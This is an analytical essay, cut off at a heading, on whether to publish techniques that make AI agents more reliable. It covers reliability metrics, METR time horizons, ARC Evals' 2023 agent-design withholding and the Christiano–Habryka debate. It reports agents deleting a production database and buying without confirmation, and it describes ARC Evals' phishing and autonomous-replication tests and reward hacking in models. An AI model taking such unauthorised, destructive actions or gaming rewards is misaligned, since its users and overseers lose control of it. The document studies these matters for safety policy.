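# When to publish methods that make AI agents more reliable

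## What a reliability technique changes, and what can be done with one

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. It may search the web, edit files, run code or change a booking in an airline's database, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and checks, is called a harness or scaffold.

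A reliability technique is a training method, prompt, checking procedure or piece of harness that lowers an agent's error rate. Companies look for these techniques because customers do not want an agent that breaks things. Safety researchers look for them too, partly to prevent accidents and partly so that they can hand some of their own work to agents. But a technique that stops an agent from going wrong also lets it get further on whatever task its user has chosen, so researchers who find one have to decide whom to tell and when. Some publish immediately, while others hold back, as the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) did with its agent designs in 2023. How much this decision matters depends on what the technique does to an agent, which has to be described more precisely than "it fails less."

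### Reliability apart from accuracy

Benchmarks for agents usually report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that this average would not have warned anyone about. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without waiting for the user's confirmation.

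Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents do not yet fit this definition. Nobody has settled whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right answer by an unsafe route, nobody can list in advance the web pages and requests it will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. They instead offer twelve working metrics, grouped under four headings that recur in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. In short, reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds, and how limited the damage is when it fails.

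| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way on repeated runs? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when conditions change? | Tool faults; altered interfaces and data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence tell the user anything? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
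| Safety | How bad are the failures? | Compliance with set constraints; severity of harm when the agent breaks one |

Calibration and discrimination are two predictability metrics that are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that claims 70% confidence for every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The Brier score penalises both faults. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because averaging could make an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% look fine.

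To measure outcome consistency, the experimenter runs each task several times, computes (2p − 1)² from the task's success rate p, and averages over tasks. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when p is one half, and subtracting that ratio from 1. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1. A 90% success rate gives a score of 0.64, 60% gives only 0.04, and 50% gives zero. Below 50% the score rises again, so an agent that always fails also scores 1.

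The metric distinguishes agents that are equally accurate but not equally predictable, as its designers intended. Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its operator can learn which tasks not to give it, and it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so nobody can tell in advance which run will fail, and it scores 0.04. But judging a technique by this metric alone is misleading, because the score can fall when an agent improves. If a technique takes a task from never solved to solved half the time, the agent is better, but its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues saw something similar in their data, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them.

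They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data, made tools fail with probability 0.2, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

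Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low everywhere. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which is a narrow base, and a single harness for each. They list the single harness as a limitation, and it is a serious one here because many reliability techniques are part of the harness. They also respond to the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a model that never errs, but say current models are a long way from that. If capability did bring reliability with it, withholding a reliability technique would achieve little, since the next model would make it redundant.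 But reliability has lagged behind capability, which suggests that such techniques are still useful.

### How small cuts in error compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right independently with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise, even though it turns an agent that usually fails the 100-step task into one that usually succeeds.

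The formula also gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. For small error rates, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles n. Even a small reduction in the error rate, from 1% to 0.9%, raises n from 69 steps to 77.

A checking step can cut the error rate tenfold without a better model if it catches and repairs nine errors in ten and adds none of its own. A vote among several attempts at each step can have a similar effect.

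Real agents don't fit these assumptions. They notice some of their mistakes and go back, which makes pⁿ too pessimistic, but they also get worse over a long session, which makes it too optimistic. In 2023 Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it had begun to make things up and turn hostile in long ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as an example of small instabilities growing into large ones. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether pⁿ describes real agents at all.

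### Ord's half-life, and where it breaks

The data come mostly from METR, which measures how long a task an agent can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve of the agent's success against those times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. That length is the agent's time horizon. People usually quote the 50% horizon.

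Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a simple model explains such curves. In this model an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord's rationale, like the one behind pⁿ, is that a long task is a string of subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

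The model predicts every horizon from any one of them. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that at that pace the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. On this account, a reliability technique shortens that delay.

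The early evidence was favorable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had measured, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord judged the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so the ratios were between 0.17 and 0.25, all below the prediction.

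Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR measured in December 2025, was much further from Ord's prediction. On the original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes (also reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The ratio is about 0.09, and Ord's model would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

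Some of that gap may be noise. METR's 95% interval for the longer figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because the suite had few long tasks. But if one takes the bottom of the interval and leaves the 27 minutes alone, the ratio is still only 0.25. (When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new suite, the values shifted somewhat, mostly within the old intervals, so the Opus 4.5 figures here belong to the original suite only.)

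Because of this mismatch, a manager who knew only the 50% horizon and applied Ord's ratio would overestimate Opus 4.5's reliability. They would give it 90-minute tasks and expect it to succeed 80% of the time, but on the logistic curve through METR's two figures, it would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

It is harder to tell from the mismatch why agents fail. One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the opening is less likely to fail in the next minute. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, giving up the constant hazard. He relied on Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fitted Weibull curves. These have an extra parameter, k, that determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and anything lower means a falling one. Hamilton found k near 0.6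 for most agents and 0.37 for people. It would take a k of about 0.48 to produce Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09, but Hamilton's estimate for that model was much like those for other agents, and Ord says this puzzles him.

The other explanation is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord had already raised in a 2025 footnote. For example, an agent could face a constant hazard on every task but have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 30 hours on the other half. When these tasks are pooled, the hard ones lower the success rate at short lengths while the easy ones keep it up at long lengths, giving an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes. The ratio is 0.16, half of Ord's prediction, even though every task fits his model.

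Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the horizon curve can't be used to tell which of the two explanations is right. For curves of METR's type, whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or even rising hazard can produce the same curve, given the right mixture of tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is only 0.09 times its 50% horizon, well below that threshold.

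Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task (this k is unrelated to Hamilton's parameter). An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass^2 of 25% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, while an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 50%. METR's agents fall between these two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 solves about a third every time, fails about a third every time, and has mixed results on the rest.

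Zhao uses this kind of agreement between runs to test the hazard. For the five frontier models on METR's original suite, the results count against a constant or falling hazard, contrary to Ord's revised view. On the newer suite, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. All these results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that runs of a task are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. Zhao leaves open whether the hazard really rises within a task or whether human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

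For a researcher weighing a reliability technique, the split into thirds matters more than the unsettled theory. A technique that removes random slips can help a lot on the tasks with mixed results, but it will do little for those that the agent fails every time, because bad luck isn't the cause. So pⁿ probably overstates how far such a technique would extend the 50% horizon. The larger gain may come at higher success rates, where occasional slips are the main obstacle. Those are the rates that matter for unsupervised work, and the ones people know least about. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord notes that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

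### The same gain serves safety and capability

The argument for treating reliability work as safety work is that an agent that makes a tenth as many errors deletes fewer databases and sends fewer wrong refunds. People can also rely on its output without redoing it, including people who would use agents to test other AI systems or search them for flaws.

The same reduction in errors also makes agents more capable. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Ord describes the original suite as a guide to how far agents could help with AI research. A technique that lengthens the horizon on such tasks moves the field towards agents that speed up AI development. Part of the growth in horizons so far seems to come from better reliability. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model, and found that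 the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Greater reliability also makes agents more useful for misuse. Breaking into a company's network takes a long chain of steps, as does moving its accounts to a new system, and a checking procedure that helps an agent recover from errors in one task will also help in the other.

Fewer errors per task don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. While a person reviews each output, that person catches the errors. But when an agent becomes more reliable, organisations are persuaded to remove the reviewer and give the agent more to do. If the error rate falls tenfold and the amount of unsupervised work grows a hundredfold,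 there will be ten times as many accidents. Greater reliability also makes matters worse if the agent is pursuing goals its user never intended, which Rabanser and colleagues warn can happen even when an agent is consistent, robust and well calibrated.

These considerations apply more to some techniques than to others. A rule that makes an agent ask before it deletes anything limits the damage and barely increases the length of task it can manage. Cutting the error rate at each step increases that length directly. Confidence estimates fall in between, because a person can use them to decide which outputs to check, and a harness can use them to retry doubtful steps with no person involved. The term "reliability technique" covers all three, but the argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rule about deletions than for the cut in errors.

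Two terms help distinguish the risks. A capability externality is a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable. The word comes from economics, where an externality is an effect on people who had no part in a transaction. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information; the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and classified these hazards in *Information Hazards* (2011). Secrecy deals with the information hazard, because outsiders cannot misuse what they have not learned. It does not remove the externality if the discoverer is a company that builds agents, because the company can still use the technique in its own products.

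### Publish, delay, share with a few, or keep it

Researchers with a reliability technique in hand have four options.

A team that invents a reliability technique can publish it. Every developer can then use it to make agents less accident-prone, and outsiders can test whether it works as well as its inventors think. But attackers and careless developers get the technique on the same day, and nobody can take it back.

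Researchers can delay publishing a method for a fixed period or until some condition is met, such as a defence being ready. The benefit of a delay depends on the rediscovery time, which is how long others would take to find the method on their own. If a rival would find it in six months, withholding it for two years gains six months at most. During the delay, accidents that the method would have prevented continue to happen.

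Restricted sharing means giving the method to chosen recipients, such as other laboratories or an evaluator, rather than to the public. Some outsiders can still check the method, and recipients can use it to make their own agents safer. But restricted sharing relies on recipients to keep the method private, and it tends to leave out academics and small developers.

A group that develops a technique can also keep it internal. This may give a company a safer and more capable product than its competitors have, so it could keep the technique secret out of caution, commercial interest or both, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. But if a safety group that sells nothing keeps a technique to itself, hardly anyone's agents become safer or more capable.

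The choice also depends on what would become public. With a published method, other people can make their agents fail less, even agents built on models the method's inventors have never seen. A measurement, such as a time horizon or a consistency score, shows how agents perform but not how to fix them. Publishing one therefore helps developers less, but it still helps. Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability evaluation to accelerate model development, because developers have to know where agents fail before they can build better ones, and their finding that consistency has barely improved shows every developer where to look. Announcing that a technique works, with a score but no recipe, falls between publishing a measurement and publishing a method. Competitors learn that a working technique exists, which may shorten the time they need to rediscover it.

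A company can let customers use an agent over the internet that includes the technique, while keeping the method private and cutting off users who abuse the service. If it instead releases the model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can run a copy and the company cannot recall it. Releasing the weights also releases any technique that works through training, even if no paper describes it, but not one that works through the harness.

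## ARC Evals withholds its agent designs, 2023

ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. It became METR at the end of 2023. The team tested whether new AI models could do dangerous things. It had to build agents for this, because only asking a model questions would not show whether it could run a scam or rent a server. A weak agent would have made a dangerous model look safe, so the team had good reason to build capable ones, but a capable agent design is also useful to anyone else who wants an agent.

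### What the agents could do

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents for early signs of an ability they named autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability can earn money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan fails. Three of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, one of them on a pre-release version, and the fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude.

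All four agents worked in the same loop. The harness sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote its reasoning and chose an action, and the harness carried it out and added the result to the prompt. The simplest agent could only run commands on a computer. The other three could also browse the web and delegate parts of a task to new copies of themselves, which started with an empty memory.

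The agents each attempted 12 tasks and finished only the easiest, such as finding a password in a file system. One of the hardest tasks was to obtain a student's Harvard login by phishing. The student had agreed to be the target, and the team would have intercepted any email. A GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions on this task. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up form.

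Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but that the tests could not rule this out for the next generation, partly because agent designs might improve quickly. The team thought so because agents often failed by repeating themselves or making things up, which can depend on the wording of a prompt. In the discussion under *ARC Evals new report*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, the team added that agents could get quite close to finishing a task and then fail because of something very small. Reliability techniques can fix such failures, so a full account of how the agents failed would also have shown how to improve them.

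### What the team published and what it kept back

ARC Evals published the report in August 2023 without the agents' code, their full prompts, the complete transcripts of their runs, or a detailed account of what the agents did well and badly. Kinniment and colleagues also removed the exact syntax of the harness from the excerpts they quoted.

ARC Evals still published the loop, the features of each agent, the name of the open-source browsing program it had adapted, and full specifications of the tasks. The report also included two small reliability fixes to the harness that anyone could copy. GPT-4 kept trying to use a command for summarising files on web addresses, so the team added a line to the model's instructions saying that this would not work. GPT-4 also failed to print variables when it needed to see their values, so the team added another line telling it to print them.

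The team also let researchers who worked on safety evaluations ask for more information, and it planned to give some of the private material to AI developers and policymakers.

Four months later, ARC Evals released most of what it had withheld. The revised *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (December 2023) includes the full prompts, each agent's results, a section on the agents' limitations and links to complete transcripts, but the code stayed private.

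| Material | August 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Task specifications | Public | Public |
| Structure and features of the agents | Public | Public |
| Results | Number of agents that completed each task | Results for each agent |
| Prompts | Two sample repairs | Public |
| Transcripts | Excerpts | Public |
| Account of the agents' limitations | Two example runs and general remarks | A section of its own |
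| Agents' code | Private | Private |

For everything except the code, then, the decision to withhold turned out to be a decision to delay.

### Caution against its own best guess

The team withheld the material for the time being as a precaution, although its best guess was that a fuller report would have lowered risk overall and done little to speed up dangerous capabilities. It also guessed that most stakeholders would have approved. But some people who had reviewed a draft for such risks had significant concerns. There was also no consensus, there had been little public discussion, and the team's own analysis was at an early stage.

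Part of this reasoning concerns the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several groups hold the same risky information and any one of them can release it. The most optimistic group then decides for all of them, even if the others would have withheld it. A group can guard against this by asking whether most of the others would agree to release the information. ARC Evals believed they would, but it applied a stricter standard and let a worried minority delay the release.

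Withholding the designs can be sensible for a few months, because the team could publish later but could never undo publication. As a standing practice it would be too strict, since almost any agent research will worry somebody. The team also set no deadline, saying only that it might publish the material once the risk was clearly minimal or further analysis had made it confident enough.

ARC Evals had a concrete reason to worry. In March 2023, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks that described some of ARC Evals' early safety tests. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, one of the first popular AI agents, which puts GPT-4 in a loop and lets it pursue a goal by itself. In a written exchange with ARC Evals, Richards said that the description of its tests had inspired him.

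The team replied that something like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway. One of its reasons was LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to each other and to other software, whose developers had built it independently before ARC Evals published anything. LangChain is good evidence that the components for such an agent were already available. It is weaker evidence that one would have appeared soon, because programmers still had to turn the toolkit into a finished agent that anyone could give a goal to. BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima, is more similar to Auto-GPT and came out three days after it, on 2 April. But Nakajima could have read the same system card, so BabyAGI does not prove independent discovery.

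A description inspired Richards. If the team had applied its August redactions to the system card in March, he would still have learned that GPT-4 could act as an agent, which was apparently all he needed. Withholding code and prompts protects the details of a design, so whether it is worth doing depends on how hard those details are to recreate.

### A reader rebuilds the agent

The withheld designs were easy to recreate. By 1 September, about a month after the report came out, Thomas Broadley had built his own GPT-4 agent on a laptop and tried it on nine of the 12 tasks (*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, 2023). It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and it also set up a Bitcoin wallet, which they had failed to do. It did worse on one task, installing a language model on a rented server, which one of ARC Evals' agents had partly completed.

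Broadley thought he had spent two or three hours improving the prompt. That is an imperfect measure of how long rediscovery takes, because he started from the team's published description of its agents and tasks. He also adjusted the prompt while working through the same tasks he reported on, which makes the result look better. His work instead measures how long the withheld parts stayed missing after the team published the rest, which was a few weeks at most.

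A reader of *ARC Evals new report* got ChatGPT to write a script that counted the dogs in a picture, a task that ARC Evals' agents had failed, by giving it only error messages as feedback. The same reader then used a commercial browsing agent to find the email addresses of two recent employees at a company in about 20 minutes, which came close to completing another task. ARC Evals replied that it was almost certainly possible to do better than its example agents, which had attempted each task only once.

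Broadley now faced a smaller version of the team's problem, with working code he didn't know whether to release. He thought better harnesses speed up capabilities as much as safety work, but any programmer could rebuild his. One commenter replied that ease of rebuilding should not affect the decision, because if the code were twice as easy to rebuild, publishing it would do half as much harm and half as much good.

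The commenter was right, and the reply applies to ARC Evals too. Broadley's quick rebuild of the agent shows that it mattered little whether the team published its design, not that the team should have published it. The design used techniques that were already public, as Kinniment and colleagues had said of their agents. The choice would have been harder if nobody else had been close to finding the method. Broadley eventually released his agent in a collection of tasks and tools that METR made public.

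### Christiano's case for sharing more

Christiano wanted the team to publish more than it did. At the team's request, he explained why in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), speaking only for himself. He defended releasing tasks, results and frank discussion of what agents do well and badly, along with small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results. His argument has three main premises.

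Christiano first argued that agents are a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like Auto-GPT works in steps that a person can read and would probably approve of. A larger model with less structure around it could reach the same level of ability if the whole system were trained end to end, meaning on its final results, but nobody would be able to follow how it worked. The more a system's ability comes from a readable harness, the weaker the model inside can be, and Christiano thought a weaker model was less likely to have learned to deceive its trainers. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require, became a serious problem.

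Christiano's second premise is that neglecting agents creates an overhang, meaning a large amount of unused ability in models that a small investment could later release all at once. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and an overhang would build up if they spent only millions on agents. Improving agents early uses up the easy gains while models are still weak, so progress is slower later, when it is more dangerous.

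The third premise is that understanding what AI can do makes it safer. Developers who underestimate their models spend too little on precautions. Even a careful developer can go wrong by assuming, for instance, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI systems can visibly do. People inside AI companies already have a good sense of what AI can do, so published evaluations mostly inform those outside. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

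In the discussion that followed, he said that someone could support sharing if they thought either that better agents of this kind are good or that knowledge of capabilities is good, and that either reason alone would be enough.

### The arithmetic of a day

Christiano estimated the effect of the overhang. He guessed that if work on agents brought AI progress forward by one day, it would slow progress by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be gone. He also guessed that a day later on is worth about twice as much as a day now, because by then researchers will be able to study systems much like the dangerous ones and policymakers will be paying more attention.

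Let r be the number of days returned and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect, measured in present days, is rv − 1. With Christiano's figures it is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm or good. This is why he called himself ambivalent about improving agents and would not have recommended speeding them up on purpose.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of r from 0 to 0.9, and he thought v could be much more than 2.

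| Days returned (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration breaks even when r = 1/v. If v is 2, the result runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days across Christiano's range for r, so the zero in the middle does not show that acceleration is harmless.

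The range could also be wider, since Christiano notes that r can be negative. Averaged over all kinds of AI progress, r must be zero, because bringing everything forward by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer and returns nothing. It is positive in neglected areas and negative in heavily funded ones. One commenter argued for a low r because people who work on agents now learn how to build better ones later. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI counted against this momentum argument, though he admitted that the question was not straightforward.

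Both inputs have become less favourable to publishing since 2023. Agents were neglected then, but large AI companies now build and sell them, which, by Christiano's reasoning, lowers r. As powerful systems get closer, a day now also becomes closer in value to a later day, so v falls towards 1. If r is now 0.2 and v is 1.5, bringing progress forward by a day loses 0.7 of a day. Someone who accepted the whole argument in 2023 should therefore be more reluctant to publish a new agent technique in 2026.

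Christiano's second estimate depends less on these inputs. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it causes, even without any special advantage for agents. If he overestimated the benefits and underestimated the harm by a factor of two each, the ratio falls to between 1.25 and 2.5, and the benefits still exceed the harm. If he was wrong by a factor of three on each, the ratio is between about 0.6 and 1.1, so either could be larger.

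Publishing a whole package can also do much more good than harm even if publishing one part of it does not. As an invented example, suppose that publishing everything about an evaluation brings 10 units of benefit and 1.5 units of harm, a ratio within Christiano's range, and that the tasks and scores account for 9 units of the benefit and 0.5 of the harm. Publishing the agent's code then brings 1 unit of each, so it has no net benefit. One would expect roughly this split, because a policymaker learns much more from hearing that an agent can run a phishing campaign than from seeing how it manages its memory.

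### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but he rejected the premise that better agents would be safe.

Habryka doubted that agents worked by breaking tasks into readable steps. Auto-GPT was supposed to do this, but he thought it did not work. He knew of no natural task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a single good prompt. Another commenter mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose developers had shown that the parts of its harness mattered. Habryka accepted this as a good example, but he thought a company that wanted a good agent would put little effort into the harness and would instead train the model end to end in complicated environments, rewarding it for finishing the job. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, because nothing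 in such training makes the resulting behaviour easy to check. He also predicted that models' written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to how they reach their answers.

Christiano replied that models already did much better when they wrote out their thoughts, and that they had learned to do so by copying people. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgments, its written reasoning and its tool use would keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences". If developers did need reinforcement learning (training by reward), he preferred a form in which an overseer scores each action on its merits and ignores its consequences. He also revised his essay to clarify that he meant improvements to the harness, not better ways of training agents as a whole.

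Habryka was right about training. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 got much of their reasoning skill from reinforcement learning. R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. Companies then used reinforcement learning to train agents on longer tasks, which improved them substantially. Reward hacking also appeared in leading models by 2025, when agents were still much less useful than people on long tasks.

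Christiano would probably have won the bet he offered. Models that reason at length in writing are far better at hard problems than models that answer at once, and agents use tools for nearly everything they do. Commenters on his essay still disagree about whether the written reasoning can be trusted. One cites experiments in which models were poor at chaining facts without writing out their reasoning, which would force them to keep writing down their steps. Another replies that models answer most hard questions correctly without visible reasoning, and that DeepSeek's written reasoning is already strange in places.

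Christiano expected people to design the breakdown of a task and to be able to approve each part. In a model trained on outcomes, the steps are still mostly readable, but they are whatever led to reward. A person can read them afterwards and may learn something, but that is a weaker safeguard.

Harnesses still matter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists outsiders' attempts at ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. In March 2026 a fairly simple agent, which searches its game logs and writes Python scripts about them, scored 50.2% on the public demonstration games. Another team's entry scored 12.3% in April. This is only weak evidence, because the entries may differ in more than their harnesses and scores on public games are not comparable with official ones. But a good harness now usually goes around a model that was itself trained end to end. The harness adds to this opaque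 part of the system, which Christiano had hoped it would replace.

This makes his first premise a much weaker reason to publish agent designs. It does not affect his third premise, which Habryka never disputed. The case for publishing agents' capabilities has held up better than the case for publishing their designs.

### METR opens its tools

METR's practice became more open. In March 2024 it published guidelines for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the abilities that a determined user could draw out of it. An evaluator who skips this step may report that a model is harmless when it was only held back by a poor harness. Someone who steals the model, or a customer who is good at prompting, could then get much more out of it than the evaluator did.

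The evaluator begins with basic training in following instructions and using tools. Next comes a set of practice tasks, separate from the real test, on which the evaluator watches the agent fail and sorts the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. An agent may hand in its answer unchecked although it has plenty of its budget left, and the harness can tell it how much remains and remind it to check.
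- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of information from earlier in the task.
- With tradeoffs, a fix that helps on one task may do damage on another. An agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of budget before it finishes.

The evaluator repairs every spurious failure, even one that first appears during the actual test. For the other two groups of failures, the evaluator uses the practice tasks to work on the most important causes, and may stop after fixing the top five if new kinds of failure keep appearing. Real failures that then occur on the test count against the agent.

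METR presented all this as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation by these rules. Even so, its approach to publishing had changed a lot since August 2023, when the team removed the detailed account of its agents' weaknesses. Seven months later, it published a long list of the ways agents fail, with suggested fixes. It also provided some baseline agents, and it expected that AI companies had much better ones, with improved browsing and better ways of managing long tasks.

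METR then released the software it used for this work, an open-source application called *Vivaria* for running agents on tasks. Researchers can use it to watch an agent fail, change the agent and quickly run it again. In August 2024 METR's *Comparison with Inspect* still described Vivaria as under active development. METR later began moving its own work to *Inspect*, a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, and advised new projects to use it too. Inspect includes agents, tools and more than 200 ready-made evaluations. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave up its private framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. Public software now commonly included the kind of code that ARC Evals had kept private in 2023.

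### Whether public elicitation is capability work

One can object that this work is capability research presented as safety research. A company that wants to sell an agent also runs it, finds out why it failed, changes it and runs it again. Reminding an agent to check its answer works as well in a commercial product, or for a criminal, as it does in an evaluation. METR's guidelines even recommend training the model for "general agency" before testing it.

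The argument that companies already have better agents is persuasive for the largest developers, but not for a small company or a criminal group with no agent team. Those groups gain by however much METR's public agents improve on the others that anyone can download. In 2023 that gain was very small, as Broadley's few hours of work on a prompt suggest. It would be larger if METR found a fix that nobody else had.

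A commenter on Broadley's post proposed a compromise of releasing the evaluation but keeping the best agents private. Developers could still test their models and other researchers could still build on the tasks, but the public would not get a state-of-the-art agent. This fits the invented example above, where the tasks and scores provided most of the benefit and the code accounted for most of the downside.

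The weakness of the compromise is that a score depends on the agent as well as the model. If the public can test a model only with a mediocre agent, the public score will be too low and falsely reassuring. If the evaluator uses an excellent private agent and publishes only the score, nobody else can check it. Broadley agreed with a reader of his post that differences in prompt quality made results harder to compare. The reader wanted a standard evaluation with a fixed initial prompt, in which only the models and the harnesses would vary.

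An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by keeping two agents. Outsiders can use a public agent of ordinary quality to compare models and check the method. A private agent with every fix the evaluator knows of gives the best estimate of the danger, and the evaluator can show it in confidence to a few trusted reviewers, much as companies now show METR some of their secrets. If the evaluator publishes both scores, readers can estimate from the difference roughly how much a better harness adds, without learning how to build one.

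Publishing scores can speed up development too. A commenter on Christiano's essay worried that companies would compete for the top result in a test of dangerous abilities, because it would show that they had the most capable model. The suggested remedy was to publish only the best result any model achieved on each task. Policymakers would still learn how capable AI had become, and no company could advertise that it had won. But policymakers would not learn which company's model needed the strictest precautions, which an evaluator has to report if its results are meant to guide decisions about particular models.

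## MIRI and Conjecture make secrecy a standing rule

ARC Evals decided what to withhold after writing its report. Two other groups set rules in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI safe, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results to itself. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a secrecy policy in 2022 that covered every project its staff might start. A standing rule spares researchers from debating each finding from scratch, but an organization has to write the rule before it knows what the findings will be.

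### MIRI keeps results private by default

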